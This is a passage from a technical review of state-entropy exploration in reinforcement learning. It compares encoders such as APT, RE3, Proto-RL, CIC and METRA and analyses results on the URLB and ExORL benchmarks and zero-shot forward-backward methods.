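Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, train the encoder and the exploring agent together. Their method, APT, takes a batch of stored images and makes two altered copies of each by shifting it slightly and changing its colours. The encoder turns each copy into 15 numbers, and a further network projects these into the space where training compares them. If u and v are the projections of two copies of the same image, the loss is

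− ln [e^(u·v) / Σ e^(u·w)],

where w runs over the copies of all the other images in the batch. Lowering this loss, called a contrastive loss, pulls the two copies together and pushes different images apart. The alterations therefore define what the encoder should ignore. If only the colour of a lamp shows whether a door is locked, training with colour changes works against keeping that information.

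The agent's reward for a transition is

ln(1 + average of R¹⁵ over the k nearest neighbours),

where R is the distance from the next state's vector to a neighbour in the batch. (The published formula encodes the current state, but the accompanying text and the follow-up paper *APS* (2021) use the next one.) The exponent is the number of dimensions, as in the volume of a ball. Combined with the added 1, it makes the reward almost a switch. If all the neighbours are at a distance of 0.5, the reward is 0.00003, and at a distance of 2 it is 10.4. APT then divides by a running average to keep the rewards on a steady scale.

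To check that the agent was reaching new game states, Liu and Abbeel counted the distinct states of the game's memory in Ms. Pac-Man. APT visited nearly 27 times as many as an agent rewarded only for staying alive.

### RE3: an encoder that never learns

Seo's group avoid the circularity with RE3, which encodes images using a convolutional network with fixed random weights. The agent stores each image's vector once and receives a reward of ln(R + 1), where R is the distance from that vector to its third-nearest neighbour in the whole buffer.

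RE3 relies on the structure of convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels in the same way everywhere in the image. Earlier work had found that this structure extracts useful features even without training. A random linear projection would roughly preserve pixel distances, so it would have the same faults as they do.

RE3's other advantage is that the distance between two stored images stays fixed. In APT, that distance changes whenever the encoder does, so the same state can earn a different reward later in training, which Liu and Abbeel name as a challenge for their method. RE3's reward for a state still falls as the buffer fills up with similar states. To address this, *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) adds a summary of past visits to the agent's input, so that the reward depends only on what the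 agent can observe.

On simulated robots, RE3 learned faster than versions with a contrastive encoder, an encoder trained to infer the agent's actions, or an encoder pretrained on photographs. After pretraining with a one-legged robot, RE3 also reached the highest entropy over the robot's true physical states, which the agent never saw.

Liu and Abbeel had found the opposite on 26 Atari games, where replacing APT's trained encoder with a fixed random one lowered the median score from 47.5% to 33.2% of human level. Seo's group also tested on Atari, and their random encoder did better than a contrastive one on six games, so the choice of Atari does not explain the disagreement. The difference in training time might explain it. APT pretrained for 250 million steps on Atari, whereas the RE3 agents in the Atari comparison had a task reward from the start, and those on the one-legged robot pretrained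 for only 500,000 steps. A trained encoder may need long training before its better distances outweigh the instability. Both Atari comparisons used only three runs per variant, so this remains a guess.

### Proto-RL: clusters as landmarks

Proto-RL, the method of Yarats and colleagues, trains its encoder on the order of events. It works on stacks of three consecutive frames:

1. Shift a stack slightly at random and encode it. Compare the result with 512 learned vectors, the prototypes, and convert the similarities into probabilities p.
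2. Encode the next stack with a slowly updated copy of the network and compute its probabilities q. Adjust them so that every prototype receives an equal share of the batch.
3. Train the encoder and the prototypes to reduce − Σ q ln p.

The encoder thus learns to predict which cluster the next image will belong to. The equal shares in step 2 prevent the useless solution of putting every image in the same cluster.

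Proto-RL also uses the prototypes to choose neighbours. APT looks for neighbours in a random batch from the buffer, which makes the reward noisy for recently discovered places. If images of a new room make up 0.5% of the buffer, a batch of 512 contains 2.6 of them on average, but one batch in 13 contains none, and the room then appears very far from everything. Proto-RL instead draws four candidates for each prototype, 2,048 in all, and rewards the agent with the distance to the k-th nearest candidate. Yarats and colleagues found that this gave steadier estimates.

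The rebalancing also changes what the agent maximises. If it worked perfectly, two rooms of equal size would supply equally many candidates, even if the agent had spent 90% of its time in one of them. The agent would then earn the same reward in both rooms, whereas −ln d(s) would give it a much higher reward in the neglected one. The rebalanced reward therefore encourages the agent to visit new places but does little to even out its visits to places it already knows.

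Even so, Proto-RL covered the state space well. Yarats and colleagues divided the true state space into cells and counted how many states in the buffer fell into each. Proto-RL's visits had higher entropy than those of the methods they compared it with. This is evidence about the data in the buffer, but it doesn't show how well the final policy covers the state space.

### CIC: skills as a training signal

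In CIC (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the policy receives an extra input called a skill, which is a random vector of 64 numbers. One network encodes the skill and another encodes a transition, which is a state and the one after it. For each skill in a batch, a contrastive loss trains the networks to pick out the transition that the skill produced. This moves the encodings of transitions from different skills apart, and similar behaviours end up close together.

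The theory behind CIC aims to maximise the mutual information between transitions τ and skills z,

I(τ; z) = H(τ) − H(τ | z),

which is high if behaviour varies widely overall but is predictable once the skill is known. In practice, the agent's reward covers only the first term, with the nearest-neighbour distance between encoded transitions. The second term enters only through the encoder's training.

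Laskin and colleagues compared the entropy reward alone with rewards that added a second term. Averaged over eight tasks, entropy alone scored 0.78, and the other versions scored 0.77, 0.71 and 0.62. The gap to the runner-up is negligible with three runs per task, but adding a term clearly did not help. Training the encoder was essential, because the policy of a four-legged robot collapsed without it. The policy also collapsed when the agent was rewarded for recognisable skills instead of entropy.

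The main experiments used the robot's physical state as CIC's input, so they are not evidence about images. They do show that measuring distance between states requires a well-chosen encoder even when the input is already a list of meaningful numbers.

### A noisy screen and a small key

Encoders can fail in two opposite ways. Let S be the true state and X the encoder's output. Their entropies are related by

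H(S) = H(X) − H(X | S) + H(S | X).

H(X | S) measures noise, the randomness left in the output when the state is known. H(S | X) measures lost detail, the uncertainty about the state when the output is known. The agent maximises H(X) and has no access to the other two.

Suppose a house has 1,000 positions and a chair in front of a screen. The screen shows 20 dots and randomly redraws each one as black or white at every step. If the encoder keeps the dots, the chair alone produces 2²⁰, or about a million, different outputs. An agent that can divide its time freely maximises H(X) by making all the outputs equally likely, so it spends 99.9% of its time in the chair. H(X) is then 13.86 nats, but the entropy of the true state is 0.014 nats, out of a possible 6.91. Curiosity-driven agents get stuck in the same way, although the agent here predicts nothing.

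If the screen and chair are replaced with a key that is either on its hook or in the agent's pocket, there are 2,000 situations. An encoder that leaves out the key's location produces only 1,000 different outputs, so an agent that covers all the positions and never touches the key gets the highest possible H(X), ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats.

A better encoder would help less than one might expect, because

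H(position, key) = H(position) + H(key | position) ≤ H(position) + ln 2.

A feature with two values can add at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy. The maximum in this house is ln 2,000 = 7.60 nats, so an agent that ignores the key can still get 91% of it. The loss is a smaller share of the maximum in richer environments, where the other features contribute more. If the key is hard to pick up and the agent carries it only 1% of the time, the key's entropy is only 0.056 nats.

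A distance reward can shrink this small gain further. Suppose the nearest stored image is at a distance of 1 because of other differences, and the key adds a difference of 0.1 in a separate coordinate. The distance rises to √(1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.005, which increases the reward ln(R + 1) by about 0.0025.

The limit of 0.69 nats applies only to the key itself. If the key opens a door to 9,000 more positions, reaching them raises the maximum entropy of the positions by 2.30 nats, and the agent benefits even if the encoder leaves the key out. The features most at risk are those that matter to a later reward but don't help the agent reach anything new.

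The four training signals suggest how each encoder would treat the screen and the key:

| Method | Random dots | Small key |
|---|---|---|
| APT | Likely to keep them, because they identify an image and appear in both copies | Helps only to separate images that are otherwise alike |
| RE3 | Keeps part of them | Keeps part of it, with little weight |
| Proto-RL | Less likely to keep them, because the next frame's dots are unpredictable | Predictable, but may be too small to form its own clusters |
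| CIC | Less likely to keep them, because they do not depend on the skill | Likely to keep it only if some skills move it |

These expectations, which are not measurements, also suggest that CIC has a similar circularity, since its skills may never move the key if the encoder does not represent it. Seo and colleagues tested mild noise directly. Averaging the features of several random encoders made RE3 more robust to Gaussian noise, and it found neighbours with similar joint positions despite different background colours. Noise that appears only in one place, like the screen, is a harder test because the agent can seek it out.

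### When the camera does not show the whole state

Even a perfect encoder cannot recover what the camera doesn't show. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, study agents that maximise the entropy of their observations because the true state is hidden. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives only partial or noisy observations.) They prove that

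H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X | S),

where X is now the observation. This follows from the identity above because lost detail, H(S | X), is never negative. High observation entropy therefore guarantees high state entropy as long as the policy stays in places where observations contain little noise. In the house, the guarantee for the agent in the chair is 13.86 − 13.85, or about 0.01 nats.

The inequality does not rule out the opposite problem, where an agent misses states because they look alike. In the paper's extreme example, every state produces the same observation, so every policy, even one that never moves, has an observation entropy of zero, which is the maximum possible in this case.

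Zamboni and colleagues trained agents in three small grid worlds and compared them with an agent that could see the true state. With little noise, maximising observation entropy worked almost as well as seeing the state. With more noise, the agents still achieved high observation entropy, but their state entropy fell well short. In the third world, where some areas gave nearly random observations and others nearly exact ones, a penalty for unreliable observations moved the agent towards the clearer areas and reduced the gap.

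The penalty requires a known model of the sensors, which is realistic for a camera's specifications but not for the contents of a television screen. Its theoretical justification is also weak, because it relies on an upper bound on H(S) − H(X) that fails in the paper's own extreme example. With S states, the bound is ½ ln S, but the difference can be as large as ln S. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes from the third experiment.

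An agent that remembers past observations can do better than one that treats each image separately. In *How to Explore with Belief* (2024), a companion paper, the agent uses its observations to form beliefs about the hidden state and maximises the entropy of the believed states.

### METRA: measuring distance in steps

A more basic criticism is that the agent shouldn't try to cover every state. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue in *METRA* that this is infeasible in complex environments, where an agent might keep finding new joint angles forever without exploring its surroundings. A robot with eight joints that can each take five angles has 390,625 poses, so it can find new ones for hundreds of thousands of steps without leaving its starting position. An exact entropy maximiser would vary both its pose and its position, as far as its body allows, but flailing is much easier to learn than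 walking and earns reward immediately.

METRA measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. It learns an encoder φ with very few outputs, two for the simulated Ant and Humanoid, and requires that φ move by at most 1 in any single step. The policy receives a random direction z and earns

(φ(next state) − φ(state)) · z.

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward depends only on where the agent started and where it ended. If a robot bends a joint and straightens it again, it gains nothing. To get a high reward, it has to reach states many steps away, and different values of z send it in different directions.

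Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods. Only METRA learned to make a four-legged robot and a humanoid move around from image input. The exploration methods, including APT, also failed to cover the floor with the Ant, where they received 29 physical quantities instead of images, so the difficulty isn't confined to image input. This is consistent with an earlier result from Mutti's group, whose entropy-maximising Ant did spread out, but with distances measured in only seven hand-picked coordinates.

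The comparison is itself biased. For the walking robots, Park and colleagues measured coverage by position on the floor, so a method got no credit for covering many poses. They also coloured the floor so that the images revealed the robot's position. In a simulated kitchen, where coverage meant completing tasks such as opening a cabinet, the exploration methods did reasonably well. There is strong evidence that entropy methods do little to make a robot travel when its body has many joints, but weaker evidence that they explore badly in general.

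Measuring the distance between states in steps would help with both the screen and the key. Any pattern of dots can follow any other in a single step, so φ has to keep all the patterns close together. If the agent needs 60 steps to fetch the key and come back, the states with and without it are 60 steps apart, however few pixels the key covers.

METRA's φ can still leave out the key, for two reasons. First, with only two outputs, φ represents the directions in which the agent can travel farthest, which in a large house are changes in position. Second, φ treats distance as the same in both directions, so it can't place two states farther apart than the shorter of the two trips between them. If a dropped key returned to its hook immediately, the agent could undo the 60-step trip in one step, and φ could separate the two situations by at most 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation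 and suggest fixing it with a distance that can differ by direction.

### Encoders in 2025 and 2026

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) repeats METRA's criticism that entropy-based exploration struggles with images. Its method, SD3, trains an autoencoder to estimate how often each skill visits a state. A skill earns more reward in states that the other skills rarely visit. A second reward depends on how far the compressed image is from a standard distribution, a distance that approximates a count of visits. The paper reports good results on image-based tasks, but an autoencoder trained by reconstruction can leave out small objects. The 3 × 3 key makes up 0.13% of an 84 × 84 image, so an autoencoder that omits it reconstructs the image almost as well.

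The older encoders are still in use. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (Park and Lee, 2026) measures novelty with RE3's random encoder by default. It rewards states at the edge of the explored region, where some actions lead to much more novel states than others.

Method names have also become less informative about how states are compared. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) includes a version of "APT" whose encoder learns to predict the next state and infer the action, with no contrastive loss. Its version of Proto-RL keeps old candidates without encoding them again when the encoder changes, so some distances are between vectors from different versions of the encoder. A good or bad result under either name may therefore be due to an encoder the original method did not use.

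Better supervision alone may not solve the problem. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which an encoder was trained to predict a walking robot's physical state from images, with the true states as labels. Its error stopped falling while it was still high. The paper's method instead guides the encoder towards the parts of the image that matter for how the robot moves, but it was developed for methods that predict future states rather than maximise entropy.

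Another way to avoid the circularity is to train the encoder on varied data before exploration starts. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first trains an encoder with a contrastive loss on reference motions, then lets the agent discover skills. The encoder no longer depends on what an untrained agent sees, but someone has to choose the motions, and that choice influences which differences between states the agent will explore.

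## Does entropy-maximising pretraining speed up later tasks?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from one benchmark, *URLB* (the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark). Before 2021, research groups tested their exploration methods on different tasks and learning algorithms, so their scores were hard to compare. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) gave every method the same tasks, learning algorithm and training budget. Entropy methods sped up learning on average when the agent received the robot's physical state, but most of the gain came from one of the three robots. Results were much worse when the agent received camera images.

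### Two million steps without a reward, 100,000 with one

The robots are Walker, which has two legs and moves in a vertical plane, Quadruped, which has four legs and moves in three dimensions, and Jaco, an arm with a three-fingered gripper. Each has four tasks. Walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, Quadruped has to stand, walk, run and jump, and the arm has to reach four different places. The procedure has four steps:

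1. Pretrain the agent on the method's own reward for 2 million steps, saving copies after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million.
2. For each task, start from the pretrained networks and empty the replay buffer.
3. Fine-tune the agent with the task's reward for 100,000 steps. For the walking robots, this is 100 episodes.
4. Divide its score by that of an "expert", an agent that trained on the task from scratch for 2 million steps.

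Laskin's group count the benchmark as solved when a method reaches close to 100% of the expert's score. They compared eight methods from three families. The methods differ only in the reward and, for some, the encoder used in pretraining. Laskin and colleagues later reran all eight for their CIC paper, with ten runs per task. The table shows averages of their per-task scores, as percentages of the expert's, for agents that receive the physical state.

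| Method | Pretraining reward | Walker | Quadruped | Arm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | none | 69 | 28 | 49 | 49 |
| ICM | curiosity: error in predicting the next state | 59 | 20 | 49 | 43 |
| Disagreement | curiosity: spread of several models' predictions | 50 | 43 | 60 | 51 |
| RND | curiosity: error in predicting a random network's output | 69 | 67 | 53 | 63 |
| APT | entropy | 73 | 78 | 45 | 65 |
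| Proto-RL | entropy | 68 | 59 | 67 | 65 |
| DIAYN | recognisable skills | 45 | 71 | 15 | 44 |
| APS | skills and entropy | 51 | 48 | 38 | 46 |
| SMM | skills and entropy | 71 | 11 | 21 | 34 |
| CIC | entropy, with skills to train the encoder | 82 | 73 | 74 | 76 |

Excluding CIC, which came out after the benchmark, the two pure entropy methods have the highest averages, but they lead RND by only two points. Laskin's group suggest that curiosity and entropy methods score alike because both make the agent's data more varied. APT's whole advantage over training from scratch comes from Quadruped, since its four-point gain on Walker and four-point loss on the arm cancel out. Proto-RL gains on Quadruped and the arm but not on Walker.

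Three of the five methods that maximise entropy in some form scored 65% or more, but APS and SMM did worse than training from scratch, so maximising state entropy does not guarantee faster learning. Laskin's group suspect the skill methods did badly because they had too few distinct skills. In an environment with fixed-length episodes, the skills easiest to tell apart may be different ways of lying on the ground.

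Earlier tests hid this weakness by ending the episode when the robot fell over. In the CIC paper, Laskin's group showed this with a one-legged robot. An agent given a constant reward of 1 per step outscored both DIAYN and ICM on the hidden task when falling ended the episode, but scored almost nothing when episodes had a fixed length.

The benchmark also doesn't count the pretraining steps. The 2 million steps without a reward are as many as the expert needs to learn a task from scratch, so pretraining makes sense for a single task only if steps with a reward are much harder to obtain. If four tasks share the pretraining, they need 2.4 million steps in total, compared with 8 million for four experts.

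### Images, and the effect of longer pretraining

Scores fell sharply when the agents received camera images. After 2 million steps of pretraining, APT reached 6% of the expert's score on Walker and 18% on Quadruped, while an agent trained from scratch reached 13% and 25%. APT scored zero on two of the arm tasks. Proto-RL reached 29% on Walker and 21% on Quadruped. The best curiosity methods did better, with Disagreement reaching 40% on Walker and RND reaching 43% on Quadruped.

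The result for APT may reflect its encoder more than entropy maximisation. The benchmark's version trains the encoder to predict the next encoded state and to infer the action, without the contrastive loss used in the original.

Laskin and colleagues expected longer pretraining to help. They averaged the scores within each family of methods and plotted them against the number of pretraining steps, for each robot and both kinds of input. In 9 of the 18 resulting cases, the score stayed flat or fell as pretraining got longer. With images, Proto-RL scored 31% on Walker after 100,000 steps and 29% after 2 million, while Disagreement's score rose from 16% to 40%.

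When APT received the physical state, its score on Quadruped rose from 34% after 100,000 steps of pretraining to 78% after 2 million steps in the later rerun, while its score on the arm fell from 71% to 45%. Laskin's group call the lack of steady improvement potentially the biggest drawback of these methods, and suggest that better fine-tuning might help.

### CIC: the same reward with a choice of skills

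CIC raised the average to 76%. On the CIC paper's preferred measure, which leaves out the top and bottom quarter of runs, CIC scores 0.77, compared with 0.65 for APT and Proto-RL. CIC's reward is a nearest-neighbour distance much like APT's, so the improvement must come mainly from the encoder and the skills.

CIC can also adapt by choosing among its skills, whereas APT has only one policy to start from. In the first 4,000 steps of fine-tuning, the CIC agent tries out different skills, each made by setting all 64 numbers of the skill vector to the same value between 0 and 1. It keeps the skill that earned the most reward and fine-tunes the policy for the remaining 96,000 steps. But the other skill methods also adjusted their skills during the first 4,000 steps and scored far lower, so having a choice of skills isn't enough unless some of them are useful.

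### A world model nearly solves the benchmark

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, found that what the agent keeps from pretraining matters a great deal. In the original benchmark, it keeps a policy and a critic, the network that predicts future reward, both trained on a reward that no longer applies. Rajeswar's group used DreamerV2, an agent that also learns a world model, which predicts the results of actions. These predictions remain useful when the reward changes, and the agent can practise inside the model without taking steps in the real environment.

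| Agent, with image input | Score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 from scratch | 28% |
| Pretrained with Plan2Explore, a curiosity method | 77% |
| The same, keeping only the useful networks | 83% |
| The same, with planning | 89% |
| The same, with a different curiosity reward (LBS) | 94% |

"Keeping only the useful networks" means that the agent always keeps the world model and discards the critic, but keeps the pretrained policy only for the walking robots, not for the arm. With planning, the agent simulates many action sequences in the world model before each step and favours those with the highest predicted reward.

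These percentages use a different expert, DreamerV2 trained on each task for 2 million frames. The final method averages 95% by the original expert scores, so the change makes little difference. Disagreement, according to Rajeswar the best of the original methods with images, had 39%. The final method is still weakest at running, with 82% of the new expert's score for Walker and 71% for Quadruped.

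The best result therefore came from a curiosity method. Rajeswar's group tried eight ways of exploring during pretraining, including APT and random actions. Curiosity and entropy methods worked better for Walker and Quadruped, but random actions and skill methods worked better for the arm. On average, every family of methods improved with longer pretraining. In a further test of the full method, scores kept rising until about 4 million steps. This suggests that the stagnation in the original benchmark came largely from how its agents reused what they had learned.

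The arm is different because it earns a reward only near its target. Rajeswar and colleagues observed that exploring policies often move the arm far from its starting position, and usually away from the target. A random policy stays closer and finds the reward sooner. When the researchers made the rewarded area smaller, the pretrained policy's disadvantage grew. This could also explain why APT's arm scores fell with longer pretraining, since a policy that has barely begun to explore still behaves much like a random one.

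This result is awkward for state-entropy maximisation because starting from an exploring policy hurt performance when the reward was rare, which is when wide exploration should help most. The data from exploration may still have been useful, since keeping the world model helped.

### SEMDICE, SD3 and K-Myriad

To evaluate SEMDICE, Lee and colleagues measured both state entropy and speed of adaptation on the benchmark's robots, so the two can be compared directly. After fine-tuning, SEMDICE outperformed all the curiosity methods and the other pure entropy methods, which supports the idea that a policy with high state entropy is a good starting point. But CIC adapted faster than SEMDICE, even though SEMDICE had higher estimated entropy on Walker and the arm.

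On Walker, RND, Disagreement and Proto-RL also reached about the same estimated entropy as SEMDICE. But in the earlier rerun, RND and Proto-RL scored almost 70% on Walker after fine-tuning, while Disagreement scored only 50%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used networks of different sizes, but it suggests that methods with similar entropy can adapt at quite different speeds.

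Xiao and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the benchmark with SD3, which trains a fixed number of skills to visit different regions. With n equally likely skills, skill z earns

ln [λ d_z(s) / (λ d_z(s)/n + Σ d_z′(s)/n)]

in state s, where d_z is the skill's state-visitation distribution, the sum runs over the other skills, and λ is a weight of at least 1. With two skills, a state that only one of them visits earns that skill ln 2 = 0.69. If both visit it equally often, it earns them nothing when λ = 1, and 0.41 when λ = 3.

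Xiao's group warn that this reward reaches its maximum as soon as the skills' regions no longer overlap, even if each skill stays in a single state. A larger λ weakens the pressure to separate the skills, and a second reward encourages each skill to visit states that are new to it. A high score for SD3 is therefore evidence for combining distinct skills with exploration, rather than for spreading visits evenly.

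K-Myriad, from January 2026, maximises the joint state entropy of up to 50 policies. When a task arrives, De Paola and colleagues evaluate every policy on it and fine-tune the best one. In an idealised case with 50 regions and one policy for each, the chosen policy would spend all its time in the region with the reward, while a single policy that covered the regions evenly would spend 2% of its time there.

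De Paola's group report that this beats starting from a random policy or from a single maximum-entropy policy, mostly on variations of the simulated Ant robot. They did not use URLB, so their results cannot be ranked against CIC's or SD3's. Testing 50 policies for one 1,000-step episode each during selection would take 50,000 steps, half the number URLB allows for fine-tuning. These extra steps matter little when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel, but they would matter with a single real robot.

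URLB is close to solved as a test of adaptation from images, apart from running. There is more room for improvement when agents observe physical states, and SEMDICE and SD3 both used the benchmark in 2025. Rajeswar's group had already called for it to be replaced with benchmarks whose environments change in appearance and physics between pretraining and fine-tuning. URLB's environment is almost identical in both phases, which favours agents with a world model.

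In one experiment, researchers added delays, noise and changes in leg length before fine-tuning. With mild and moderate changes to Quadruped, the pretrained agent did better after 100,000 steps than an agent trained from scratch for 1 million steps.

### Fast adaptation without full coverage

A high score on URLB is weak evidence that the agent has covered its environment. Eight of the twelve tasks involve standing or moving, with rewards that guide the agent at almost every step. An agent that has learned to balance and move its legs has a head start on all eight, even if it has missed many other states. It can also make up for gaps during fine-tuning, when it takes another 100,000 steps in the environment. Rajeswar's group found that planning with the pretrained model alone, without fine-tuning, generally gave weak results, and they attribute part of the difference to information the agent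 collected only during fine-tuning.

A low URLB score doesn't prove poor coverage either. The benchmark empties the replay buffer before fine-tuning, so an agent may have collected excellent data and still score badly because its last policy is a poor starting point. In theories of reward-free exploration, by contrast, exploration is judged by the data it collects.

URLB also averages over a few tasks, whereas the theory covers every possible reward. In the two-step example from the discussion of coverage, the maximum-entropy policy almost never visits the state s*. Suppose a designer tests it on four tasks, each rewarding a different state chosen at random from s* and the 100 states behind action A. There is a 96% chance that no task rewards s*, in which case the score does not reflect how rarely the policy visits it.

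Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the diversity of the data. They argue that a general measure of diversity is hard to construct, while fine-tuning works for every kind of method. Diversity is indeed hard to measure for robots with dozens of coordinates, but a partial measure is possible. Mutti's group, for example, counted visits on a grid of two chosen coordinates. Publishing such counts next to the fine-tuning scores would at least reveal large gaps in those coordinates. An entropy estimate like SEMDICE's is less useful for finding gaps, since missing a few states barely changes it.

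There is also a theoretical argument that even coverage and fast adaptation go together. Lee and colleagues take it from earlier work by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine. It defines the cost of adapting to a new reward as the reward the agent still misses out on plus the divergence of its new visits from its pretrained ones. For the worst possible reward, this cost equals the largest value of

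KL(d⁺ ‖ d),

where d is the pretrained policy's state-visitation distribution and d⁺ is that of a policy that is optimal for some reward. If d⁺ could be concentrated on any single state, the largest value would be ln(1/d(s)) for the least visited state, so the best preparation would be a uniform d.

But when no policy can achieve a uniform d, the policy with the highest state entropy may prepare the agent poorly for the worst case. In the two-step example, the worst case for the maximum-entropy policy is a reward for visiting s*, which carries a penalty of 2.80 nats. A policy that chose actions A and B equally often would have lower state entropy, but its worst-case penalty would be 0.29 nats.

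## Is the collected data good enough for any reward?

URLB discards the collected data before fine-tuning, so it does not test whether the data alone are enough for any reward. A direct test keeps the data and discards the agent that collected them. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on simulated robots in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* and released the data as a benchmark called ExORL.

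### Collect, relabel, learn

ExORL has three steps:

1. An exploration method runs for 1 million steps without a reward and stores every transition (the state, the action and the next state).
2. A program computes the reward of a new task for each stored transition.
3. An offline learner, which cannot take any steps in the environment, trains on the labelled data. The researchers then measure how much reward its policy earns.

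The data came from the eight original URLB methods and from random actions. The 12 tasks include four for Walker, running forwards and backwards for a two-legged Cheetah, and reaching each of four corners of a maze.

An offline learner chooses the action with the highest estimated value, but it can't correct an overestimate for an action that is missing from the data. Online learning largely avoids this problem. Overestimates also spread, because the estimated value of one state depends on that of the next. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, an overestimate of 0.1 at every step can build up to an error of almost 10.

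Three of the five learners in ExORL were designed to prevent this. TD3+BC pulls the policy towards the actions in the data, CRR imitates only the better actions, and CQL lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. The other two are behaviour cloning, which imitates the data, and TD3, a standard method with no such protection.

Plain TD3 usually did best on exploratory data. Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data leave fewer actions untested, and that the protective methods then keep the policy too close to behaviour that served no task. Behaviour cloning failed, as one would expect, since it imitates an agent that was only exploring.

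Trained on a single Walker data set, TD3 nearly solved standing and walking, but its running score was well below the best possible. Data from a curiosity method (ICM), an entropy method (Proto-RL) and a method that combines skills with entropy (APS) gave similar results, all much better than those from random data. Running scores were also low on Cheetah, which the researchers attribute to too little exploration of fast movement. With the robot arm, random data gave better results than data from any exploration method because the exploring agents moved the arm away from the targets, as they also did in Rajeswar's experiments.

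The researchers varied the Walker data from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, and more data helped every method. DIAYN's data were best when the dataset was small and ICM's when it was large, so neither pure entropy method came first. Scores for running began to level off before reaching the optimum.

The early data also mattered. When the learner trained only on later parts of ICM's buffer, it did worse than with the whole buffer.

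### Exploratory data against data from one task

Most earlier offline data sets came from agents learning a particular task. Yarats and colleagues compared one such data set, the buffer of an agent trained to make Walker stand, with one collected by Proto-RL without a reward. Across standing, walking, running and flipping, TD3 scored on average 106% higher with the Proto-RL data. The standing agent's data worked well only for standing.

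Another experiment used an agent that pursued a task and Proto-RL's exploration reward at the same time. The data it collected while learning to stand were good enough for learning to walk, but the data from running forwards were not good enough for learning to run backwards. An agent has to stand before it can walk, whereas running forwards and backwards take it through quite different states.

When trained on 25% exploratory and 75% task data, TD3 did nearly as well on the new task as with exploratory data alone. TD3+BC could not make good use of the mixture.

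### Measuring the lowest score

ExORL reports a score for each task or an average over tasks. Zhang and colleagues also report the lowest score over the rewards they tried, which is closer to the guarantee in the theory. Their agent sees a series of rooms in first person and has to open doors to move between them. After exploration, the researchers rewarded a single state-action pair, chosen at random, and computed a policy with BCQ, an offline learning method that only considers actions similar to those in the data.

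The table shows the lowest score across the tested rewards as a fraction of the best possible score, averaged over five runs. All three agents maximised Rényi entropy of order 1/2.

| What the agent spread out | 2,000 samples | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| States, with a bonus for random actions | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| States only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

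Covering states alone was not enough, but at 8,000 samples, the bonus for random actions closed about 80% of the gap between the other two agents. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying varied actions in each state, which a simple bonus largely achieves.

The table does not compare Rényi with Shannon entropy. Zhang's method needed 8,000 samples for its average score to pass 0.8, while MaxEnt needed 16,000. But MaxEnt uses a different entropy measure, covers states instead of state-action pairs, and trains its policies differently, so the result cannot be credited to Rényi entropy.

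In larger tests on Atari games and simulated robots, BCQ trained on 100 million stored steps for each game and 5 million for each robot. Zhang's data led to better policies than RND's in six of seven environments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy trained on Zhang's data scored 8,100 points, against 4,740 for RND's. In Solaris, RND's data led to a lower score (1,416) than random data (1,508). These tests used each environment's usual reward and did not include a method that maximises Shannon entropy.

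For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers also made up two rewards, each for passing through a different distant room. The first room has two doors but only one key. From the same data, BCQ found a policy for each reward that opened the correct door and reached the chosen room. This is good evidence that the data supported two conflicting uses of the key, though only for two destinations.

### Agents that accept a reward at test time

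An offline learner needs a new training run for each reward. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to avoid this by training an agent once, on data without rewards, so that it can then produce a policy for a new reward almost immediately. Recent papers call such agents behavioural foundation models.

The best-known method, forward-backward representations (FB), starts from the fact that the value of an action depends linearly on the reward:

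Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′),

where M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ after action a in state s. Up to a constant factor, this is the visitation model of Bolland and colleagues. M also depends on the policy, so the agent would need a different M for every policy it might want. FB approximates all of them with two networks:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′).

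F and B each return d numbers, ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the data, and the vector z identifies the policy. To handle a new reward r, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over a sample of the data. It uses this average as z and always takes the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

If the factorisation were exact, this policy would be optimal for every reward. But d is finite, and *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) points out that the policies are then exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. Its example is a ring of n positions where the agent can step left or right. With successor features, a related method, two features (the cosine and sine of the position's angle) are enough to reach any single position.

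The same two features fail for a slightly different reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 at either of two opposite positions. Their features, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), add up to zero, so z is zero and the agent rates all actions equally, even if its data cover the ring perfectly. Good coverage is therefore necessary for such an agent but not sufficient.

### Three data sets for the same agent

Touati and colleagues tested FB and ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks, using ExORL data collected with RND, APS and Proto-RL. They set d to 50, or 100 in the maze. The agent learned the reward from 10,000 labelled samples for most tasks, but received the goal directly in the maze. The table gives FB's average scores out of 1,000 in each environment, calculated from the paper's per-task results.

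| Data collected with | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND (curiosity) | 654 | 513 | 606 | 710 |
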